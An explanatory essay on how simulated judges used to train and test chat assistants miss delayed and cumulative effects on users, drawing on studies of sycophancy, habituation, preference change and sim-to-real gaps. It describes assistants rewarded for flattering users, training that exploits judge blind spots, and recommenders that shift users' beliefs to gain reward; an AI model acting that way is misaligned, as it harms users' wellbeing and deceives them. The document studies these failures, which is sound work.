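# Delayed and cumulative effects missing from simulated human judgement

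## Simulated judges and the episodes they rate

A simulated judge is a model whose verdict replaces a person's when a developer trains or tests an AI system. Developers of chat assistants use simulated judges because they want verdicts on far more replies than people could rate. Most simulated judges rate a single reply or conversation, with no memory of the ones they rated before. Some of an assistant's effects on its users take longer than a single conversation to appear.

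Suppose a woman asks an assistant every evening for a month to look over the emails she wrote that day. Each time, the assistant praises them and fixes a comma or two, and she leaves pleased. To check the assistant, its developer sets up thirty simulated users, gives each one a different day's emails and asks for a rating out of ten. Each simulated user is meeting the assistant for the first time, gets a pleasant answer and rates it nine. By the end of the month, the real user may skip the praise unread, or feel unable to send anything unchecked. She may have learned from an angry client that she promised something she shouldn't have in an email from the first week. The simulated ratings would be the same whether or not any of this had happened, because each simulated user experiences only one day.

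### Three kinds of simulated judge

*A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces user simulation to statistical models of choice from the 1950s, which estimate how likely people are to prefer one option to another. It counts preference models, language-model judges and simulated conversation partners as ways of simulating a user.

A *preference model*, also known as a reward model, takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out one number. The recipe became well known through *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, and the researchers fitted a model to the rankings. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, the fitting assumes that

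$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

A reply that leads by one point should therefore win about 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by two points about 88%. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding a constant to every score leaves these percentages unchanged. People only have to do the comparisons once (for InstructGPT, on about 33,000 prompts), and the fitted model can then score any number of new replies.

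A *language-model judge*, which needs no such fitting, is a general-purpose language model that receives a text to grade and a written rubric, and returns a score or a label. Its grades depend heavily on which text it gets. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) wrote two rubrics for *GAUGE*, a study of customer-service agents at Amazon. Under the first, the judge graded like an operations supervisor and saw the customer's goal and the agent's database calls. Under the second, it rated how the conversation had felt to a shopper, with the goal and the calls removed. OpenAI also uses language-model graders in its safety tests, including one for replies that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, listed in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card (2025).

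A *user simulator* takes the conversation so far and a description of the user, such as a persona or a goal, and writes the user's next message. Some simulators also rate the assistant. Developers either prompt an ordinary language model to role-play a user or train a model on messages from real users, and the two kinds resemble real users to different degrees.

Cost explains much of the demand for simulated users. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid 107 people to hold 909 conversations with assistants for *SimulatorArena*, a benchmark that compares simulated users with real ones. The conversations took more than 20 minutes each and cost around $10,000 in total, or roughly $11 apiece. The team's simulators cost less than 3% as much. Human studies are also hard to repeat, because the next round will involve different people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of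 User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, add that a half-trained model cannot harm a simulated person.

Training requires many more conversations. An October 2026 experiment in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) drew on a pool of 100,000 conversation openings and had the assistant attempt each sampled opening eight times. Going once through such a pool with human partners would cost nearly $9 million at the *SimulatorArena* price. The experiment's conversations were shorter than those in *SimulatorArena*, so the actual cost would be lower, but still more than most research groups could afford.

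### One round of training

The loop that Suh and colleagues used is typical of training on whole conversations.

1. The user simulator receives a goal, for instance to make a text more concise. The researchers extracted these goals from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The assistant does not get the goal and has to work it out from the messages.
2. Simulator and assistant exchange messages until the simulator ends the conversation or five turns have passed. A turn here means one user message and the reply to it. The limit of five covers 91% of the conversations in WildChat.
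3. Two language-model judges receive the whole conversation along with the goal. Each returns a whole number from 0 to 10, and the average of the two is the reward.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its replies. It compares several conversations on the same task with one another. If four of them score 5, 6, 6 and 9, the average is 6.5, and the adjustment makes replies like those in the last conversation more likely and replies like those in the other three less likely.
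5. The next task begins. Simulator and judges receive a new goal and an empty conversation.

The last step is the one that matters here. A model can carry something over from an earlier conversation by only two routes: the earlier text is in its input, or the earlier conversation changed its weights. In this loop the input holds the current conversation and nothing before it. As for the weights, *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains assistants with the same family of algorithm, states the usual practice outright: the researchers freeze the simulator before the assistant's training starts and leave it fixed until the end. The assistant's own weights, meanwhile, change round after round. Whatever works on the simulator accumulates in the assistant, while the simulator meets the ten-thousandth conversation exactly as it met the first. (A few research groups have built simulators that store a state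 between sessions.)

With a preference model the loop is shorter still. The assistant gets a prompt and writes one reply, the preference model scores it, and the episode is over. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes this arrangement, fitting a preference model and then optimising the assistant against it, as the standard framework. For InstructGPT the quantity to maximise was, leaving aside an optional term that protects older skills,

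$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the assistant in training gives reply $y$, $\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. That term charges the assistant for drifting away from its starting point, and its purpose is to stop the assistant from exploiting errors in the preference model. It measures distance from an earlier model, so it holds no information about what a reply does to a user later on.

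*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* notes that developers can collect new comparisons on the improved assistant and fit a new preference model to them. Each new comparison is still between replies to a single prompt.

### Training and testing

In testing, the same kinds of judge score the assistant, but its weights don't change. The developer uses the score to decide whether to release the assistant or which of several candidates to keep. Bodhwani and colleagues describe the common form of this testing, which they call a gate. Simulated customers talk to each candidate, a language-model judge scores the transcripts at a few cents each, and the candidate with the higher score goes forward.

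The gate worked well for rough sorting in their audit. They ran it on 25 configurations of models from six providers, about 3,700 transcripts in all, and compared its ranking with a check on whether the customer's task had been completed. The rank correlation was 0.94. Release decisions usually depend on comparisons between candidates of nearly equal quality, and there the gate did much worse, favouring the weaker candidate in 31% of pairs.

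If a judge used in testing cannot register an effect, the developer does not learn about it. If the judge is used in training, the effect is also missing from the score the algorithm is raising, so the assistant may get better or worse on it. The line between the two uses is not very firm, though. Bodhwani and colleagues point out that teams tune their systems against gates as well as reading them, and a team that tries many variants and keeps the best scorer is also optimising, by hand.

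Developers have other sources of information. In the system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI separates offline evaluations, which use prepared conversations, from online measurements of the live product, which it says can detect changes in how users behave. Live users have a history with the assistant, but these measurements are available only after it is deployed.

### Where the unit of judgement lies

An *episode* is the unit that receives one verdict. A *session* is one unbroken period of use by a real or simulated person, and weeks of use consist of many sessions. In practice, an episode rarely extends beyond one session and is often much smaller.

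For InstructGPT, the episode was a single reply. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) formally describes this training as treating the entire reply as one action with one reward. The human labellers behind the preference model worked within the same limit. At first they also had to mark whether a reply was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text, and asked instead about things a labeller could see on the page, such as sexual or violent content. So the narrow view came at least partly from the labellers, before any model stood in for them.

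Suh and colleagues widened the unit of judgement to a whole conversation, whereas Naous and colleagues, at Google Research and Georgia Tech, had their simulators rate every turn. Earlier trained simulators produced messages without verdicts, so training needed a separate judge. The new ones write a hidden assessment before each new message, which the researchers call a *latent evaluation state*. It contains a first-person thought about the last reply, a rating from 1 to 5, a note on whether the reply followed the instruction, a label for the user's reaction (critique, praise or neutral) and, unless the reaction is neutral, a summary of a few words. In one example, a simulated user wants to build a browser extension. The assistant misunderstands the request and gets a 2, then writes broken code and gets a 1, then gives a useful explanation of the error and gets a 5.

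The simulators were trained on ratings inferred by a language model, because WildChat records what users typed but contains no scores. Naous and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, read 135,901 real conversations and infer what the user thought of each reply from the reply's quality and the user's next message. In nearly 85% of the 238,636 resulting assessments, the user had neither complained nor praised, so the rating is an educated guess. The researchers then trained open-weight models to produce the assessment and the message together. The simulators' average turn ratings had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.40 with scores that real people had given the *SimulatorArena* conversations, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for models of the same sizes that were only instructed to play a user. The advantage was clear for the two smaller sizes but within the noise for the largest.

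The ratings worked about as well as a separate language-model judge as a training signal. Training a small assistant on three-turn conversations, with the average turn rating as its reward, raised the share of requirements it met on a checklist benchmark from 28.8% to 41.4%. Using the same simulator with the separate judge raised it to 41.1% but took more than twice as much compute.

Two design choices limit what these simulators can take into account. First, the instructions restrict the hidden thought to what a normal person can verify at a glance, such as the format or whether the reply covers every part of the request. This is sensible for realism, since few users check facts as they read, but it also means the simulator makes its whole judgement at the moment of reading. Second, although the simulated user rates every turn, the reward is an average over three turns, so the episode is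 still one short conversation. On the third turn, a simulated user can be annoyed that the assistant has repeated a mistake from the first, but not about anything from an earlier conversation.

Safety tests have similar limits. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), a viewpoint article from a group centred on King's College London, reports that many mental-health benchmarks grade only the last message, and that newer ones tend to use five turns, which is short enough to annotate reliably. The harmful spirals that worry the clinicians often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Some tests are longer. The article cites a 40-turn test that OpenAI published in October 2025, but that is still a single conversation and far shorter than many of these spirals.

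### The claim under examination

Simulated judges rate one episode at a time and carry nothing from it to the next, so they miss the effects of an assistant that appear over time. Training an assistant against such judges therefore favours behaviour that scores well in each episode but harms people over many.

The claim has two parts, one in each sentence, and the first can be true while the second is false. A judge with no memory leaves something out, but training against it does no harm if the replies that please people today are also the ones that serve them over a month. The second part is true only if some replies please people today but don't serve them over a month, and training leads the model to produce those replies.

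## Delayed effects, cumulative effects and changes in the judge

By the thirtieth evening, the woman who has an assistant check her emails has changed somewhat since she rated its first reply. Her *personal state* is what she carries from one session to the next, such as trust, tiredness, skill, habit and attachment. A few symbols can show where this state enters a rating and where a simulated judge leaves it out.

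### A small model

Number the episodes 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let $t$ stand for any one of them.

- $h_t$ is the person's state when episode $t$ begins.
- $a_t$ is the assistant's act in that episode, either one reply or its whole side of a conversation.
- $g(a_t, h_t)$ is the *episode rating*, the verdict the person gives at the end of the episode, on that episode alone. It depends on what the assistant did and on the state of the person judging it.
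- $h_{t+1} = f(h_t, a_t)$ is the person's state when the next episode begins. The function $f$ describes how an episode changes the person.

Over $T$ episodes, a real person's ratings add up to the sum on the left, and a typical simulated judge's to the sum on the right:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} g(a_t, h_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} g(a_t, h_1)$$

They differ in one subscript, because starting every episode fresh fixes $h$ at its starting value.

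An example with invented numbers shows how much the subscript can matter. Suppose the woman rates a reply with praise 9 on the first evening and takes off 0.2 for every evening of praise she has already had, while she would rate a plain correction 7 every time. This decline in response with repeated exposure is called *habituation*. By the twelfth evening she rates the praise below the plain correction. Over thirty evenings her ratings of the praise total 183, while plain corrections would have totalled 210. Thirty fresh simulated users give the praise a total of 270. Each is already a perfect copy of her as she was on the first evening, so simulating that evening more accurately would not close the gap.

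Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a fuller model of this kind by extending a standard model of step-by-step decisions. In their version, the AI's acts can change the "cognitive state" of the person scoring them, meaning anything that affects the person's evaluations. One of the eight objectives they compare scores every act as the person would have in their starting state, and they offer this as one possible reading of training against a preference model. Their example is a therapy chatbot trained against the preferences that a user, Charlie, had at the outset. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot will go on encouraging them, even if he would have come to question them later.

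### Three omissions

A *delayed effect* is a consequence of one episode that appears only after the person has rated that episode. One episode followed by a wait is enough to reveal the effect.

A *cumulative effect* comes from many episodes together and is small or invisible in each. To find one, a researcher has to vary the number of episodes and compare people on the same date.

A *change in the judge* has happened when the same reply $a$ would now get a different rating, so that $g(a, h_t)$ differs from $g(a, h_1)$. Asking people to rate an old reply again would reveal the change.

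Delayed and cumulative effects happen to a person whether or not the ratings reflect them. A change in the judge is a change in how the person rates. It can be harmless, as when someone no longer needs the long explanations she liked at first, or it can be the first visible sign of damage. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a misleading headline gets a recommender more engagement today but reduces the user's trust in its later recommendations. A system that looks only one step ahead will always choose the headline. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

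Even a judge that detects tiny harms well often can't account for a cumulative effect by deducting for each harm separately. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives several reasons. Repetition can make an answer more credible. A request for personal information becomes more persuasive once the user trusts whoever is asking, and details that a user shared for separate tasks can reveal much more in combination. The order of replies also matters, since a later reply may correct an earlier mistake. In all these cases the harm comes from the series as a whole, and the right deduction for any one reply depends on the others.

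### A regretted purchase and a month of flattery

A man asks an assistant which of two vacuum cleaners to buy, gets a confident answer and rates the conversation 9. A week later he finds that the vacuum doesn't work well on dog hair. This effect is delayed but not cumulative, because it came from a single conversation. His 9 was honest, because he had no complaint at the time. If he then rates the assistant's next recommendation lower because he trusts it less, the judge has changed as well. A simulated user with no memory of the first conversation or its outcome will miss both the disappointment and the loss of trust.

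Ratings from real users show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations in which a user handed over a value-laden decision or message got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when the transcript also showed that the user had acted on the result in a way that didn't fit their own values. These transcripts often contained regret, and some users who had sent a message Claude drafted came back to write "it wasn't me". The two groups consist of different conversations, so the figures don't track one person's opinion before and after acting. They also include only regret that users voiced in the same conversation, and someone who buys a bad vacuum cleaner on an assistant's advice may never return to that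 chat.

Daily flattery is harder to classify. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants, including a three-week study of a representative US sample. Over the three weeks, people using a sycophantic assistant, one that readily affirms what users say and believe, reported lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. Given a choice of response styles, most participants preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood.

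This looks like a cumulative effect, although three weeks of exposure alone can't prove it. The first conversation might have caused the harm after a delay, and ruling that out requires a comparison group that has one flattering conversation and then waits three weeks. The preference for flattery matters more for simulated judges. In the invented example the woman tired of praise, so a simulator with a memory would have detected the problem. If she never tires of it, her ratings stay high all month while her satisfaction with other people falls, and even a complete and accurate record of $g(a_t, h_t)$ would show nothing wrong.

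### Long conversations and long use

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, describe a user who shows signs of mental-health trouble ten times. If all ten come in one conversation, the user may simply be curious or exploring the subject. One sign a week for ten weeks may point to a much more serious pattern, even though the two records contain about the same amount of text.

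A judge that rates ten weekly sessions separately sees only one sign at a time, and each may look minor. The judge needs the whole history with dates, because without dates the sessions could just as well be one long evening.

The assistant may not have caused the signs, but they are still evidence about $h_t$, and the right reply depends on $h_t$. General information about low mood may be enough for a person who mentions it once, but badly inadequate for someone who has mentioned it every Monday for ten weeks. The same reply therefore deserves a lower rating in the tenth week than in the first. Calling this a change in the judge stretches the term a little, since the user may not notice that the reply has become inadequate. If the earlier replies made the distress worse, there is also a cumulative effect.

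A long conversation is a poor substitute for long use because turns and tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text) do not measure elapsed time. Mitchell and colleagues borrow a distinction from the study of narrative, between the space a story takes to tell and the time that passes inside it. A novelist can cover ten years in a sentence. Between two sessions a person sleeps, acts on the advice, hears what friends think of it, gets out of practice or changes her mind about what she wants. The short form $f(h_t, a_t)$ hides all this. A fuller version would be

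$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t, a_t, d_t, e_t)$$

where $d_t$ is the time until the next session and $e_t$ is whatever else happens to the person meanwhile. Adding turns to a conversation leaves $d_t$ out of the picture. A 40-turn safety test like the one OpenAI published can show whether a user gets irritated by the thirtieth turn, but nobody forgets how to write a letter in an afternoon.

Long conversations do reveal some problems of their own. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which accumulated text alone led models to give delusional replies. A long test can catch this change because it is in $a_t$, the assistant's side. Adding dates to the text may not be enough to make a language model a good judge of long use. Mitchell and colleagues also cite several studies in which models misjudged the passage of time even when exact times were available.

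Mitchell and colleagues define *longitudinal effects* as effects that appear or grow stronger only as the interaction gets longer. They sort the risks into four classes.

| Class of risk | Examples | Why time matters |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-affective | Attachment to the assistant; emotional reliance that gets in the way of human relationships | Bonds strengthen as the assistant remembers more, and social habits shift under sustained use |
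| Cognitive | Loss of skills; too much trust in the assistant's answers | Skills fade through lack of practice, and trust drifts as use becomes routine |
| Epistemic | Reinforced delusions; converging political or moral views; persuasion spread over many sessions; shifting goals | Small shifts add up, and each may be too slight for a test of one session to detect |
| Clinical | New or worsening mental-health problems; compulsive use | Onset and escalation show only across a series of sessions |

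These classes group effects by what is harmed, whereas the three omissions group them by why a rating misses them. Most entries in the table are cumulative effects. The vacuum cleaner purchase does not clearly fit there, because one short conversation was enough to cause it and further use would not have made it worse. A developer who tested only for longitudinal effects in this sense could still miss bad advice whose consequences take time to appear. The evidence for the entries is uneven. For the loss of skills, for example, the article relies partly on studies of satellite navigation.

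### The demanding tutor

All four classes are harms, although the definition doesn't require that. For example, a maths tutor might make students attempt each problem before it explains anything. In the first week they find this annoying and rate it 5. By the exam some are glad of it and would rate the same treatment 8. The learning is a benefit that builds up over many sessions, and the rise from 5 to 8 comes from a change in the judge. Simulated students who are always in their first week will keep rating it 5.

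Research on teaching gives this case some support. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (2025) summarises work on "desirable difficulties", such as spacing practice out, mixing topics and recalling material from memory, which slow students down at first but help them remember more in the long run. It also cites a study in which students in active classes, where they worked on problems instead of only listening, learned more but felt they had learned less. In a survey reported in *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, students in classes with a lot of group activity were also less likely to agree that they had learned a great deal (67.5%, compared with 77% in classes with little). These figures describe what students felt, so they can't show whether the students were wrong.

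Other results conflict with this. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial, students felt they learned more in the active sessions than in the lectures. Allen and Baughman (2016) found mixed results in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, a small study of 39 students. Students who took part in a live experiment showed more knowledge and confidence than those who worked with ready-made data, but were no more satisfied with the class.

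An immediate rating of demanding teaching can evidently be favourable or unfavourable. The medical school study suggests that experience may explain its result, since its participants had completed a degree and a year of medical school and may have been better at judging their own learning. In the symbols above, $g(a, h)$ would then be higher for a more experienced $h$, as the tutor example requires. But undergraduates and medical students are different people, so to show a change in the judge, researchers would have to ask the same students about the same teaching twice.

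### Blind questions and blind respondents

A rating can miss later effects because of the question or because of whoever answers it. The man with the vacuum cleaner is a real person with a complete memory of his own life, and he still gave the conversation a 9. The fault was in the question, which covered only one episode and was asked before the outcome existed. A simulator that reproduces his answer perfectly also gives a 9, so better imitation can't remove this fault. The rankings that contractors made for InstructGPT have the same fault, since nobody asked them what had become of the user a month later. The remedy is to change the question, for example by asking for a *hindsight rating*, which is given after the outcome is known or simulated.

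Real people draw on past experience even when a question is only about today, but a blind respondent has none to draw on. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five consecutive days. The chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations for one group and a profile drawn from a questionnaire for another, while for the control group it retained nothing from one day to the next. Participants filled in the same scales after every session. Their ratings of competence and usefulness rose by about 0.14 points per session and those of closeness by 0.15, or roughly 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in these trends.

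The control group's chatbot remembered nothing from previous days, so its memory can't explain the rise. The most likely explanation is that the participants had changed. Some of the rise may have come from the topics, which were different each day. The figures also exclude the 108 of the 1,107 starting participants who did not complete all five sessions, and these people may have been less pleased with the chatbot.

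The participants found the replies about as appropriate on the fifth day as on the first, but their ratings of usefulness and closeness changed over time. A simulator without a memory would have missed those two trends, so what a developer loses by resetting the judge depends on what the judge has to rate.

One trend missing from simulated judgement is that people became more generous towards a chatbot whose memory had not grown. Giving a simulator a history should make it more realistic, but may also make it more lenient towards a familiar assistant.

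Missing delayed effects and missing cumulative effects need separate fixes. A simulator that remembers the past month perfectly would still rate the vacuum cleaner conversation 9 on the day, because it doesn't know how the purchase will turn out. A simulator that learns the outcome but has no memory of earlier conversations can lower its rating of the advice, but it won't reproduce how a person tires of repeated praise. Even both fixes together may miss the effect of daily flattery on a user who enjoys it, since she remembers all of it and has no regrets. Detecting that effect requires measuring how her life is going as well as asking her opinion of the assistant.

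### When a changed preference is a harm

Advice, teaching and therapy are supposed to change people, so a change in a person's state is not in itself bad. Li and colleagues make this point to guard against a misreading of their own argument, and cite studies in which people felt less lonely just after using AI companions. They argue that an assessment has to name a specific adverse outcome and then examine whether using the assistant leads to it.

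Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from manipulation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives a reason why these distinctions are hard to draw. A person who changes her mind because she has learned something is better informed, so an assistant can reasonably aim at her later view. But a person who drifts into a new way of life may end up with different values that are no better or worse informed than her old ones.

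Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a numerical example. Bob does not want a recommender to show him conspiracy theories, and it loses 100 points for the first one. But seeing it turns him into a believer, who awards 100 points for each one after that. If every act counts at the value Bob gives it at the time, converting him gives a positive total from the third step, whereas by his original values the total is never positive. Letting his original values decide seems right here, but the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence seems welcome, such as a boy who hates his first piano lesson and loves all the later ones. The functions $f$ and $g$ are identical in the two stories, so we can't use them to determine which influence is harmful. So replacing $h_1$ with the real $h_t$ does not guarantee a better objective, since a judge that changes along with Bob rewards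 the recommender for converting him.

So the standard has to come from outside the model. One candidate is later regret, which lets the person concerned judge. It works for the vacuum cleaner and for messages that "weren't me". It fails when the change has altered the person who would have to regret it, as with Bob. Sharma and colleagues found real cases of this kind. Users had adopted false beliefs that the assistant confirmed, and some had ended relationships or lost money. Most still held the beliefs afterwards, and these conversations got more thumbs-up than average. People also regret sound advice that turned out badly by chance, so regret doesn't always mean the advice was bad.

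Measuring wellbeing can reveal a harm that the user doesn't connect with the assistant, such as the lower satisfaction with other people in the flattery study. Psychologists have tested scales for satisfaction and for how much meaning and growth people find in their lives. But a user who grows lonelier may be lonely because of the assistant or may use it because she is lonely, so the measurement needs a comparison group. Timing also matters, because the demanding tutor's students might report less satisfaction than students with an easier tutor in the middle of term, and more after the exam.

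A third option is to test what people can still do without the assistant. The result doesn't depend on their opinion, but a lost ability isn't always worth worrying about. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. In their view, the loss matters when the skill is integral to seeing the world accurately, or to judging and acting by one's own values. The woman with the emails could take such a test by writing to a client without help. She has lost little if her commas have got worse, as long as the assistant is there to fix them. But if she can no longer tell when she is promising something she shouldn't, she is worse off even with the assistant, because she has to notice when it gets that wrong.

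## How simulated users differ from real ones

People who come to feel badly served usually show it. They reply more curtly, double-check the answers, argue, stop following the advice or stop coming back. If simulated users did the same, a developer could notice some slow harms from their behaviour alone. The claim under examination assumes that they don't, and there are three likely reasons they might not.

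The simulator may store no state, in which case a simulated user in the fourth week cannot be tired of something that happened in the first week.

The training data may lack examples of delayed and cumulative effects. Developers train simulators on collections such as WildChat, one conversation at a time. A person who loses patience with an assistant often closes the window, which leaves no message to imitate. *MIMESIS* adds that ordinary logs record what users say but generally omit why they say it and how they felt about the last reply.

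A chat model can usually describe how a tired or distrustful person behaves, but it may not behave that way when it simulates one. Developers have trained it to be helpful and forthcoming, and it may remain so in the role.

Comparing real and simulated users within a single conversation helps to separate these causes, because the simulator's input contains everything that has happened so far, so a lack of storage can't explain a missing reaction. Storing more between sessions might be enough if simulated users behave like real ones within a conversation, but not if they don't.

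### Easier customers

Several comparisons use tau-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and retail customers by consulting and changing a database. A language model normally plays the customer, but in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the role to 451 people. The participants all talked to the same agent and followed written instructions, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, so the researchers could also measure how much groups of people differ. They then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks.

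The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the real ones. About 29% of the human messages were short, compared with 1% of those from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 15% of the human messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. People also complained more. One told the agent "This is ridiculous", whereas a simulated customer would typically offer to try something else. GPT-4o changed approach in 19.1% of its messages, and people did so in 8.4% of theirs. These figures come from software that searched all the messages for certain words and patterns, so they describe the general tone of the conversations but not how a customer reacted to a particular mistake.

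Zhou and colleagues combined six scores into an index from 0 to 100. Four cover behaviour, one covers how closely the agent's success rate with simulated users matches its rate with people, and one covers the ratings customers gave afterwards. Comparing one group of people with another gave a score of 92.7, while the best simulator, built on DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

Zhou and colleagues' GPT-5.2 agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. *MIMESIS* reports a larger gap for newer models, with success rates of 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading models played the customer. But its agent was GPT-5.5, and its figure for human customers is also 63.6%. If *MIMESIS* reused Zhou and colleagues' human data, some of the larger gap may come from a better agent.

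The ratings were also too generous. Zhou and colleagues examined GPT-5.1, whose ratings were about as accurate as the average simulator's. It rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than the human participants did, a gap of more than half the scale, and its own willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher than they rated theirs. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. Only the question about using the agent again concerns a later session, and the model's answers to it were among the most inflated.

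In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that the results also depend on which model plays the customer. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on tau-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and in 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who updated the simulator between two tests could mistake the 9-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

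The team also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, each of whom completed four tasks from a set of 18. The set had three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. With US participants, the success rates at each level differed from the simulated rates by an average of 15.1 percentage points, with errors in both directions. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, but with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five.

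The researchers chose the hardest tasks because every simulated run had failed on them, and some of those failures must have been bad luck, so part of the gap on these tasks would appear even with a perfect simulator. Luck can't explain the gap on the moderately difficult tasks, because there it would tend to push the human figure up towards the overall average of about 68%. The average error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the same simulated customer represents some people much better than others.

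Participants in both studies pursued assigned goals. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) instead started from 1,000 conversations in which people had used a chatbot for their own purposes, in 16 areas including cybersecurity, songwriting and mental health. They summarised the task in each conversation and had seven simulators attempt it with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. They then compared the real and simulated conversations on eight features, including feedback, emotion and writing errors.

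The simulated users were again easier to deal with. They gave much more positive feedback, expressed joy more often and volunteered more about their relationships and plans. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while the six simulators that were prompted chat models wrote between 309 and 2,102. The seventh, a model trained on real users' messages, wrote only 90. Liu and colleagues used only conversations in which the user had sent at least four messages, so this comparison, too, leaves out real users who gave up after a reply or two.

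All these differences appear within one conversation. Missing storage therefore can't be the only thing wrong with simulated users.

### Customers who did not buy

A study participant told to book a flight has no reason to lose interest in it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead compared simulated customers with people deciding whether to spend their own money. The data came from a Chinese matchmaking service whose AI sales agent writes to parents looking for a partner for their adult child. Of 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a verified payment.

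Chen stopped each conversation 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the customer's messages. At each point a simulator received the real conversation so far and a profile of the parent, and wrote the next message. A second language model then placed the real and simulated messages on a scale of closeness to buying: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4). The error is the simulated stage minus the real one.

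Across 374 conversations, the average error was 0.09 for parents who eventually paid and 0.40 for those who didn't. Non-buyers resisted the sale in 25.1% of their real messages but only 13.5% of the simulated ones, and they considered a purchase in 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones. One real parent wrote "Busy" where the simulated parent asked "How much?" The share of non-buyers' messages at the deciding stage was 4.3% in both versions, so the simulator did not add purchases.

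The error also depended on what the agent had just done. After a sales pitch, 45% of real customers and 75% of simulated ones were considering a purchase. After a neutral question, the two figures were nearly equal. An agent trained against these simulated customers would therefore get too much credit for pitching.

The study makes every comparison at a message the real customer sent, so it shows how people wrote while they were still answering. It doesn't measure when they walked away, despite its title. It also covers one service in one country, where parents often refuse indirectly, as Chen notes.

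Chen then told the simulator it could be uninterested, impatient or evasive. The error for non-buyers fell to 0.10, but the error for buyers went from 0.09 to −0.19, which means the simulated buyers had become too reluctant. The gap between the two errors hardly changed, from 0.30 to 0.29. Chen concludes that prompting can't fix the problem because the simulator became more resistant overall without getting better at distinguishing which users should resist.

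That conclusion looks too strong. A parent knows her budget and how seriously she is looking, while the simulator has only the conversation and a profile. Suppose a simulator produced every possible reply exactly as often as real customers do at that point. It would still seem too keen beside the customers who later declined and too reluctant beside those who later paid, because nothing in its input says which kind of customer it is playing. The instructed simulator fits this description fairly well. If we weight the two groups by their real numbers, its average error is about 0.02 of a stage, compared with 0.31 before the instruction. (The instructed test covered only 200 conversations, so these figures are rough.)

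On this reading, a few sentences giving the model permission to resist were enough to produce most of the missing resistance. That supports the third cause, since the model could evidently write like a reluctant customer but didn't by default. The remaining error comes from the customer's private intentions, which are part of her personal state. A developer would have to supply those, because even a skilled role-player can't infer them from a conversation that doesn't reveal them.

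Permission doesn't always work, though. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some features of the simulated customers' behaviour moved closer to people's, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

In an example from *MIMESIS*, two models playing a customer showed less reluctance than a human participant, and a third showed more. The instructions describe a customer who dislikes sharing personal information and wants to swap a desk lamp for the cheapest one available. The human hesitated only briefly, asking why the agent needed his name and postcode before giving them. Two leading chat models handed over the details without hesitating. The larger of the two *MIMESIS* simulators, whose training rewarded it for difficult behaviour such as refusing to clarify, kept refusing and finally asked for a transfer.

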